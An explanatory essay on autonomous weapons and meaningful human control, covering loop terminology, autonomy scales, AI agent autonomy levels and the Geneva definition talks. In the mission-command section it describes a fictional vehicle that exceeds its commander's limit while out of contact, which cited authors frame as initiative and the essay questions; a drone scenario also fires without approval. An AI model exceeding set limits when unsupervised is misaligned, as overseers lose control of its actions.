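# Autonomy and meaningful human control in weapons and other AI systems

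## What do autonomy and human control mean for a weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Official definitions differ in their details, but Sari (2026) observes in a University of Exeter working paper that most are based on the capacity to select and engage targets without human help. Human control is people's power to determine or limit what such a system does, before it starts or while it is running. States, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how much of that power people must keep. They often use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the Modern War Institute at West Point traces to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation.

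Autonomous weapons are already in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, counts mines among them. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also lists close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles at short range, and some "loitering" munitions, which fly around an area until they find something to hit. None of these requires artificial intelligence. Apart from mines, militaries mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can step in. The ICRC sees militaries moving away from these practices as they bring AI into targeting, build swarms and widen the range of targets. Sari expects much the same, because machine learning lets a weapon recognise targets in busier and less predictable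 surroundings.

### A munition that hunts radars

Suppose an air force wants to fly through a region that its enemy defends with surface-to-air missiles, which depend on radar to find aircraft. The air force has a munition that is a small uncrewed aircraft carrying an explosive charge and a radio receiver. Its engineers have stored a target profile in the software, the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack. Here the profile is the frequency and pulse pattern of one family of air-defence radars. A commander picks a stretch of desert and a period of two hours, approves the profile and orders the launch. The munition flies to the area and circles. When the receiver picks up a signal that fits the profile, the munition dives on the source and explodes. If it detects no matching signal within the two hours, it destroys itself.

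In this example, people chose the area, the time and the target profile and launched the munition, which then selected the radar and the moment to strike. At launch, nobody in the air force knew whether it would hit a radar at the northern edge after ten minutes, one in the south after an hour and a half, or nothing at all. The ICRC considers this ignorance typical of autonomous weapons. Their users do not choose, and probably will not know, which particular person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

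The weapon "selects" a target by a mechanical process. Its receiver detects radio pulses, and its software compares them with the stored pattern. If two radars match at once, the software applies a rule the engineers wrote, such as choosing the stronger signal. "Engaging" the target means applying force to it, here by diving and exploding. The ICRC objects to saying that weapons make "decisions" because, it argues, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The objection is fair, but the machine still determines what the weapon hits, which a person would determine with an ordinary gun.

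Under the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets itself. Autonomy in navigation, such as an aircraft steering itself to the search area, is not enough, and neither is the ability to lock on to a target that a person has already picked. If the operator had pointed to one particular radar on a map and the munition had only homed in on it, the weapon would fall outside the definition, although much of the hardware might be identical. The ICRC also excludes computer tools that suggest targets to people, since a person then decides whether to act on the suggestion.

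A close real-life counterpart to the example is Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) that searches for enemy radars and attacks them. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", meaning that it needs no attention after launch. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares it with the HARM, a homing missile that also attacks radars. The HARM has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation and a range of about 55 miles, while Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles.

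That difference in time matters a good deal for control. Whoever fires a HARM can form a view of the target area that will probably still hold when the missile arrives. Over two and a half hours, a radar crew can drive into a village, or refugees can stop beside them, so the person who launched the weapon may have judged a situation that no longer exists. Brookings likens loitering munitions to airborne mines, and the comparison fits insofar as a person puts each weapon in place and a later event sets it off.

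### The people around the weapon

The operator runs the weapon, which in the example means entering the coordinates, starting the launch and watching the screen, if there is one. The commander decides on the attack and is accountable for it. One person can do both jobs, but in most armed forces different people do them, with different information. The operator may see the munition's position and the signal it has found. The commander is more likely to know why the air force wants the radar destroyed and what else is happening in the desert that day.

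Lena Trabucco, an international law scholar who writes for the Modern War Institute, divides the life of an autonomous weapon into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement. She argues that people make choices at every stage that shape what the weapon later does. In the radar case, engineers chose how closely a signal must fit the profile before the munition dives. A campaign planner allowed weapons of this type into a desert and perhaps kept them away from a city. These choices fixed much of the outcome before the operator sat down.

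Human control and human judgement are easily confused. Control is the power to steer, limit or stop the weapon, while judgement is a person's own assessment of whether and how to use force. If an operator has an abort button but doesn't know what the munition has found, they have some control but little basis for judgement. A commander who studies the area carefully and then launches a munition that no one can recall has exercised judgement, but after launch retains control only through the limits set beforehand.

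### In, on and out of the loop

The most common way to describe a person's role in an attack uses the engineering idea of a loop, in which a system senses, acts and senses again. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons this way. With a person in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a person on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With people out of the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets without any human input or interaction.

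The radar-hunting munition could come in all three versions. What separates them most clearly is the effect of the operator's silence.

| Place of the operator | When a signal fits the profile | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop (must approve) | The munition sends a request and keeps circling | No strike |
| On the loop (can veto) | The munition reports the target and prepares to dive | It strikes |
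| Out of the loop | The munition dives, and no link exists for stopping it | It strikes |

Only the on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop versions are autonomous weapon systems in the sense used above, because the in-the-loop version needs further human action before it can attack. Similarly, Human Rights Watch (2013) found that the US Department of Defense's category of autonomous weapon systems includes weapons both with and without human supervision.

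Manufacturers sell several of these arrangements, sometimes in a single product. The Harop, a larger relative of Harpy, carries a camera and a satellite link. An operator can use them to pick targets throughout its six hours in the air, according to FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* (SEAD means suppressing enemy air defences). For the smaller Mini Harpy, IAI advertises a fully autonomous mode and a "man in the loop" mode. The same weapon can therefore need a person's approval on one mission but not on the next, and people who inspect it on its launcher will not always be able to tell which mode it will use.

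DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the "loop" vocabulary is appealing because it describes the relation between people and automated processes in simple terms. But a scenario of Trabucco's shows how those terms can mislead. A drone spots what its software takes to be enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It asks the operators to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer, and six noncombatants die. The request for approval suggests that a person is in the loop, but because the drone can fire without a reply, the operator has only a veto and a few seconds to use it.

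In 2012, Human Rights Watch applied the term "fully autonomous weapon" both to weapons with nobody in the loop and to those with human supervision so limited that the person on the loop makes no practical difference. The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's assigned place in a procedure, but they don't establish whether that person has the time and information to change the outcome.

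### Machine autonomy and moral autonomy

Philosophers use the word "autonomy" differently. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, an autonomous being governs itself. It acts on principles that it can examine and then adopt or reject, so other people can hold it to account for what it does. Machine autonomy is a much less demanding idea. *Losing Humanity* defined it as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision, and added that the level can vary greatly between machines. It is best understood as relative to a task and a setting. The munition can find radars in a desert without help, but the same receiver might be useless in a city full of transmitters.

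The radar-hunting munition has machine autonomy but no moral autonomy. It did not adopt its target profile for reasons, and it cannot assess whether a particular radar is worth destroying or refuse the mission. A landmine is an even clearer example, because it needs no supervision once a soldier has buried it, yet nobody would say it governs itself. The distinction matters because moral autonomy implies choice and blame, and machine autonomy is not a basis for either. When an engineer calls a weapon autonomous, the word describes how tasks are divided between people and equipment, which is no reason to hold the equipment responsible for the attack.

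### The law of war and the talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate over autonomous weapons:

- *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only against the former.
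- *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- *Precautions* oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Distinction requires the commander in the desert to consider whether anything except an enemy radar could emit a matching signal. Radars are an easy case because the ICRC classes them, when military, as military objectives "by nature", along with tanks and warships, and their status seldom changes between launch and strike. By contrast, a civilian truck that the enemy has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. Proportionality is harder to judge, even with radars, because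 the harm depends on who is nearby, and the commander does not know which radar the munition will find. The duty to take precautions might lead the commander to shrink the search area, shorten the two hours or insist on a link for calling the munition back. The ICRC states in a summary of its position that the people who use the weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with the law.

The main forum where states have discussed whether autonomous weapons need their own rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a proposal. The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2016. The group first met in 2017, according to the UN disarmament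 office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. In November 2026 the parties gave it two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding.

### What a machine can do and what people must decide

People who argue about these weapons, in Geneva and elsewhere, often confuse the question of what a machine can do without help with the question of what people must still decide. Engineers can answer the first with trials. They can fly the munition over a test range a thousand times and count how often it dives on the right radar, dives on the wrong one, or misses a radar altogether. The second question is legal and moral, and trial results are relevant to it but can't settle it. A high success rate may give a commander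 good reason to trust the receiver, but it can't establish whether destroying a radar next to a village is worth the likely deaths, or whether a commander may launch before anyone has decided that.

*Losing Humanity* shows how easily an answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to the other. It argued for a ban partly on the grounds that a soldier must read people's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that a robot could not do this. That is a claim about what machines can do, and better machines could weaken it. The ICRC's claim that people must fulfil the law's obligations, however sophisticated the weapon, does not depend on how well machines perform, so rebutting it would take an argument about law or ethics. A weapon's ability to work without people also doesn't settle whether it should be allowed. Anti-personnel mines work with nobody present,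 and most states have banned them.

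## Does more autonomy always mean less human control?

More autonomy sometimes means less human control, but not always. The commander using the radar-hunting munition, for example, can gain a great deal of control without anyone changing the munition. For almost fifty years, engineers have treated autonomy and human control as two ends of one scale, so that any increase in the machine's autonomy reduces the operator's control. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" rest on the same assumption.

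### Ten levels on one scale

The best-known version of the scale comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could search the seabed and recover objects with machines that they operated from a distance. A computer on such a machine might do nothing by itself, or it might complete a whole task and report afterwards, and their list of ten levels covers the steps in between. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints it. In shortened form it runs:

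| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
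| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

A munition that needs an operator's approval to strike is at level 5, one whose strikes the operator can veto is at level 6, and one with no radio link is at level 10. The scale counts each level as one step, but the steps are different kinds of change. Between levels 2 and 4, the operator sees fewer options. At level 5, a strike doesn't happen if the operator fails to respond, but at level 6 it does. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mostly in what the operator finds out after it is too late to stop the strike. Moving from level 8 to level 7 means the operator no longer has to ask for a report, while moving from level 7 to level 6 gives the operator the power to prevent an attack.

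Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later replaced the single level with a separate one for each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the munition that needs approval, the receiver collects signals and the software compares them with the target profile, both without human help. A person then decides whether to strike, and after approval the munition dives automatically. This describes the weapon much better than "level 5" does, but the model still assumes that within each stage, more work for the machine means less for the person.

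Shneiderman complains that even the four-stage model implies that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. They told designers to consider an operator's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Those effects matter for control because an operator whose skills have faded may keep the same formal authority but be much less able to use it.

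Shneiderman quotes Sheridan himself as remarking in 2000 that the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected". Their use continued to spread. The US Society of Automotive Engineers, for example, grades self-driving cars from 0 to 5 on the same principle, with the car taking over more of the driving at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators at work, agreed in a reply to their colleague David Kaber that models of this type may describe people's behaviour in complex systems poorly, and that the models' predictions often do not match what happens in real operations.

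### Autonomous from whom, and for what?

A deeper objection is that a machine's autonomy can be judged only by specifying from whom and for what it is autonomous. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) calls autonomy a "relational and situated notion". An agent is autonomous from somebody or something, with respect to a goal it is pursuing or a resource it needs, and is otherwise dependent. The radar-hunting munition can find a radar without its operator, but it depends on the air force for its coordinates and target profile, and on the enemy for a signal, since it can't detect a radar that its crew has switched off.

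*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) separates executive autonomy, which concerns the means of reaching a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. The munition has a little executive autonomy, because its software determines when and where to dive, but no motivational autonomy. Much of the alarm about autonomous weapons in popular writing is about machines with goals of their own, and a level on a scale doesn't show which kind of autonomy a machine has.

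*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A surveillance drone that avoids storms, watches its fuel and flies home when damaged is highly self-sufficient, even if it does nothing without an order. A landmine can do almost nothing, yet nobody can direct it once a soldier has buried it. Engineers can therefore make a machine much better at looking after itself without giving it any more freedom, and a crude machine can have more freedom than is safe.

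Bradshaw and colleagues were responding to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board had examined many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels. It called them "counter-productive" and urged the Pentagon to abandon levels altogether. Its main argument was that a mission consists of many functions, several of which run at once, and each can divide the work between people and machines differently. While an operator considers whether to approve a strike, for example, the munition is steering itself, so it sits near the top of the scale for navigation and in the middle for attack. The board found that designers who aim for one level for the whole vehicle concentrate on the computer and neglect the people working with it. It wanted designers to assign each function explicitly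 to a person or a machine, and to expect the assignments to change with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person involved.

The board concluded that the armed forces were using too little autonomy, and it criticized talk of levels partly for feeding fears of machines out of control. It still kept some of the idea of a line, describing autonomy as "a continuum" from human control of every decision to delegation under high-level supervision. Its point about simultaneous functions holds whether or not one shares its wider aims. The board also reported that 170 people might support a single drone patrol. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft had moved the human work elsewhere, although a large staff doesn't guarantee that any one person controls the result.

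### Automation and control as two dimensions

Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a system can be high on both, as a phone camera is. The camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, while the photographer previews the picture, chooses the moment and can tap the screen to focus elsewhere. Riding a bicycle involves a lot of control and little automation. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automatic and leave no time for anyone to step in, and Shneiderman groups defensive weapons with them. Mousetraps and landmines are low on both.

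Too much automation or too much human control can cause deaths. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing left out of the user manual, so pilots had no training in overriding it. A train driver with unlimited control, on the other hand, can take a bend too fast, so some railways fit equipment that enforces a speed limit. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) keeps the same two-axis scheme and calls the two failures "over-automation" and "over-control".

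Shneiderman's most instructive case is a pump for pain relief. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed dose. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control, but it needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses and a cap on the total over one to four hours to prevent an overdose. In the design Shneiderman prefers, the patient still presses the trigger, sensors and software calculate a suitable dose within the limits, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre. The machine does more than in the simpler designs, but people also have more control, because the patient, the staff and whoever set the limits each control something different.

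The two-axis diagram has weaknesses. Shneiderman admits that nobody has objective measures for either axis, so the diagram can show that automation and control vary separately but not how much of either a system has. It also places landmines at low automation because they are simple devices, although a mine attacks without any human decision at the time and the ICRC counts it as an autonomous weapon. The horizontal axis thus conflates sophistication with independence from people. Phone cameras and hospital pumps also operate among people who want them to work, whereas a munition faces an enemy who wants to fool it or cut it off from its operators.

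### One munition, two missions

Human control over the radar-hunting munition can change while its autonomy stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that protected emitters (transmitters the air force may not attack, such as a civilian airport's radar) appear at a rate of 0.002 per square kilometre per hour, and that the receiver wrongly accepts 5% of them as enemy radars. The expected number of wrong acceptances is the rate of appearance multiplied by the area, the time and the error rate.

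| | Wide mission | Narrow mission |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | 400 km² | 25 km² |
| Search time | 9 hours | 30 minutes |
| Protected emitters expected | 7.2 | 0.025 |
| Wrongly accepted, on average | 0.36 | 0.00125 |

A single munition can strike only once, so the chance of any wrong acceptance is more useful than the average. If the emitters appear independently of one another, that chance is about 30% on the wide mission and about one in 800 on the narrow one. (An enemy radar might draw the munition away first, which would lower both figures.)

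Both missions use the same hardware, software and target profile, and the operator cannot intervene after launch in either. Both would be at level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Yet the commander has cut the expected errors by a factor of 288 only by choosing a smaller area and a shorter time. To match that on the wide mission, engineers would have to reduce the receiver's error rate from one in twenty to about one in 5,800.

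If enemy radars were scattered as evenly as the protected emitters, the narrow mission would also find 288 times fewer of them. It is worth flying only when the air force already knows roughly where the enemy radar is. Better knowledge before launch, from a scouting flight or an intercepted signal, gives the commander more control here without anybody steering the weapon.

Proposals to regulate autonomous weapons also include limits on area, time and target, and it is easy to see why from the numbers, but these limits don't amount to control by themselves. The rate of 0.002 is an average over a region. If the 25 square kilometres happen to contain an airport whose radar runs all day, the chance that the receiver wrongly accepts that radar is 5%, forty times the figure in the table, and only a commander who has looked at the map will know. The limits also restrict how much can go wrong, but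 they don't establish that the attack is worth making. A small, fenced minefield has tightly limited effects too, yet nobody decides whether the person who steps on a mine ought to die. And if the two sides agree a ceasefire ten minutes after launch, the commander of the narrow mission can only wait out the remaining twenty minutes.

### Grading the autonomy of AI agents

In the past two years, designers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser, have again begun to define levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator, at the lowest level, directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences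 while the agent leads. At the top two levels, as summarized in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the agent asks an approver for permission only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only watch.

Feng and colleagues use an example to show that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice. The same model, with the same tools on the same computer, receives a request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and only the user's role changes. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit, and the two divide the reading and data analysis. When the user is a consultant, the agent runs the project, and the user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.

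Feng and colleagues define autonomy as operating without the user's involvement, so more autonomy means less user involvement. But they separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use and what it can change with them. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy, but if its only tool is a calculator, it has low agency and can do little damage. The munition on its narrow mission is in much the same position, since nobody supervises it but its reach is small.

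Other proposals draw such scales differently. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) sets out five levels for software work, based on four kinds of authority, and matches each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's list. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses six levels, and already at level 3, "limited autonomy", the agent may decide when to hand control back to a person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several schemes, including one from 2023 by Morris and colleagues. In that scheme the AI is the consultant at level 2, whereas in Feng and colleagues' level 3 the user is the consultant. A company that reports only "consultant level" therefore leaves unclear whether the AI or the user has that role.

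These grades are useful for deciding what else a system needs. The TrustX framework, which sorts a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. Feng and colleagues suggest having an independent body issue certificates that describe an agent's behavior to other developers. Both proposals assume that more checks around the system can make up for less human involvement in each action. The smaller search area is based on the same reasoning, which works only while somebody has the time and information to set the checks well.

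### Where the trade-off is real

Autonomy most clearly reduces human control when decisions must be fast. If a missile will hit a ship in ten seconds, the crew may not have time to approve each shot. If it lets the system fire without approval, it gives up its judgement of that particular target, though it can still set conditions in advance, such as letting the system fire only at objects that move as fast as a missile. Better screens might save a second or two, but they can't remove the conflict, because the reason for automating a task is often to save the time that people take. A 2016 Defense Science Board study lists rapid decision-making among the operational problems that autonomy can ease.

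Lost communications create a similar conflict. If the enemy jams the radio link to a munition that needs approval to strike, the munition can't attack anything. If the operator had only a veto, the operator loses it, and the munition will strike any signal that fits unless its designers have programmed it to hold off when the link fails. Jamming can in effect move a weapon from level 6 to level 10 in the middle of a mission. However good the interface is, the designers have to choose in advance whether a failed link means losing the attack or losing the veto.

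A weapon that keeps learning while in use can become harder to control because its test results go out of date. The calculation for the two missions relied on an error rate of 5%, which engineers would have measured on a test range. If the software adjusts its target profile after each flight, that measurement describes an earlier version of the weapon, and the commander is setting limits for a machine whose current behaviour nobody has tested. An air force can avoid this by freezing the software before each mission and testing every update, but it then loses the quick adaptation that made learning attractive. The operator would notice a lost radio link, but may get no sign that the software has changed.

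Liu and Xu (2025) claim in *Human-controllable AI* that human control becomes more important as machines become more autonomous. This is plausible as a view about what people ought to do, but it doesn't follow that control will remain possible. Liu and Xu would match the machine's authority to the risk, with full freedom for routine jobs such as data entry, human supervision for medium-risk jobs such as content moderation, and a purely supporting role in high-risk work, where they place surgical robots and autonomous weapons. But a weapon that only supports a human decision is no longer autonomous in the usual sense. For such weapons, then, they are choosing control over autonomy, which implies that the two can conflict.

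### Replacing "control" with "command"

Some military researchers would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that constant oversight is too slow for combat and depends on radio links that an enemy will attack. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, who used it for instructions fixed in advance, modelled on the directives that patients write about their future medical care.

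Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander explains an operation's purpose, intended result and limits, and lets subordinates work out how to carry it out. Armed forces call this freedom to improvise within limits "disciplined initiative", and Hepworth and colleagues want to extend it to machines.

They illustrate the idea with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and helicopters can't come because of enemy air defences. The commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks the middle one, which is partly covered by trees, prioritises concealment over speed, and tells the vehicle to send a notification with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time. When dust starts to reveal its position, the vehicle slows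 down, which adds 2 or 3%. Then it meets a fallen tree. The detour will add 7%, so the vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the request doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour at once. While it is on the way, the commander receives the news and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Much of what the commander does in this story is control, if control includes limits that people set before a machine starts its mission. The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Hepworth and colleagues describe meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and the ability to intervene. Control in that sense is lost when the link fails, but the munition's narrow mission shows that people can still restrict a machine substantially without a link.

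The story is also weak evidence that machines can take part in mission command, since Hepworth and colleagues wrote its fictional vehicle to understand its orders. Robert Bunker had earlier judged several principles of mission command, including following the commander's intent and using initiative, only partly applicable to machines. Drawing on their story, Hepworth and colleagues now answer "yes" for the commander's intent and "yes", within functional bounds, for initiative. They accept that mutual trust, another of the principles, doesn't carry over, since a machine can't trust its commander in return.

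The vehicle's behaviour at the fallen tree is more troubling. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that it exceeded the commander's threshold, and they present this as initiative in the service of the mission. With a dying soldier on board and the commander out of reach, a human driver might well have done the same, and most people would approve. But the vehicle broke the limit at the one moment when the commander could not enforce it. If the radar-hunting munition treated its boundary the same way, it could follow a promising signal three kilometres outside its 25-square-kilometre area because its mission was to destroy radars. The figure of one in 800 holds only if the munition stays inside that area.

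## At what point does a weapon count as autonomous?

Under most official definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it selects its own targets, but Britain and China have at times used definitions so strict that probably no existing weapon meets them. The definition matters because the rules that states are drafting in Geneva apply only to weapons that fit it.

### Definitions based on targeting

Under the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in 2023), a weapon is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 wording, which Conn (2016) quotes in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, expressly included weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The directive classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they are meant to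 engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A missile fired at one particular ship is semi-autonomous even if it finds the ship by itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating these definitions over replacing them.

The ICRC's definition is almost the same, but the ICRC applies it to mines, which the directive leaves out. The ICRC also introduced the idea of "critical functions" to the Geneva talks. These are the functions whose automation raises legal or moral concerns, unlike navigation, sensor management and fault-finding, which modern weapons automate mostly without controversy. According to Sari, the ICRC listed four critical functions in 2014: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it included searching, identifying and tracking under "selecting".

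### Definitions that no existing weapon meets

British military doctrine of 2011 and 2017 used the word "autonomous" only for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action accordingly. The radar-hunting munition does not understand why the air force wants radars destroyed, so it does not qualify, and neither does any other weapon in service. The British government could therefore say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2018 it told the GGE that systems such as the Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at close range, can detect targets that fit a controller's parameters but cannot both detect and select them "based on their own reasoning".

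Britain has since moved away from this test without adopting a national definition in its place. In Geneva in 2022, it joined the United States and four other countries in a paper that refers to identifying, selecting and engaging targets but does not require the machine to understand anything. In 2023, a House of Lords committee noted that the government had no operational definition and urged it to adopt one.

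China proposed five characteristics of autonomous weapons in a 2018 working paper. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It must also kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban on such a narrow category might be easier to agree on, but it would achieve little, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons and few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop.

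### Automatic, automated and autonomous

The British test relied on a distinction once common in writing about weapons. An automatic device responds to a trigger in one fixed way, as a mine responds to pressure. An automated one follows more complicated rules, such as those a ship's gun uses to compare the speed and course of approaching objects. An autonomous one works out for itself how to reach a goal. In 2015, the American defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz described the three as points on a spectrum of complexity with no clear boundaries.

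Many authors gave up the distinction, partly because nobody could say where "automated" ended. A program with ten thousand rules may look as if it reasons, while a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples, performs fixed arithmetic on its inputs. Complexity is also a poor guide to lawyers' concerns. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) traces the legal and ethical problems to the fact that sensor processing, rather than the weapon's user, determines the exact object, time and place of a strike. This is true of both a buried mine and a drone with a neural network. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, accordingly adopts a definition based on selecting and attacking targets, similar to the American one.

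The old distinction did capture a real difference in predictability. Engineers can list the conditions under which a rule-based gun will fire, but with a trained network they can often only estimate those conditions from tests. The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) addresses part of this problem outside its definition, by calling on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

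### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report by consensus, and paragraph 25 of that report is now the closest text to a common definition. The delegates call it a "working characterization", which leaves states free to change it in a later instrument. Its wording differs from the December draft in several places.

| | December 2025 draft | Paragraph 25, September 2026 |
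|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Ability | "can identify, select, and engage" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
| Death | Not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| People | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |
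| Targets set by people | Setting target parameters doesn't exclude a weapon | The same, but determining a specific target or "specific group of targets" does |

The phrase "capable of" bases the test on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. China had tried to change this on 31 August by proposing to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It worried that a device for lighting up a battlefield might count as a lethal autonomous weapon because it could hit someone. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, replied that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose, citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved highly effective against tanks. China's wording would also have excluded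 the radar-hunting munition, which was designed to destroy equipment.

A test of capability also doesn't require proof that a weapon has ever attacked by itself. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition with what the panel called a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that the panel's account doesn't establish that the munition selected targets entirely on board. Under paragraph 25, the Kargu-2 would count as autonomous if it could find, choose and kill a target by itself, even if an operator had approved every strike in Libya. The Mini Harpy would seem to count in either of its two modes.

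In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Sari is less happy with the wording. Read literally, "capable of" might cover any sensor or computer that could contribute to an autonomous attack, even if it had never done so. States might then have to review such equipment under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, which requires legal review of new weapons. Sari doubts that the GGE has made clear whether it intended this.

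The phrase "operating together" adds to the difficulty. Under the earlier requirement of functional integration, a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have qualified, because the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch presented "operate together" as simpler language with the same meaning, but the EJIL: Talk! post disputes this. In a network where a drone finds a target on one occasion and a ground radar finds it on the next, the parts of the "weapon system" change, and it may not be possible to list them in advance.

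This criticism of the drafting is fair, but the stricter wording also had a weakness. An armed force could have put the target-recognition software on a separate vehicle and argued that the missile worked without it. The looser wording removes the advantage of splitting up a system this way.

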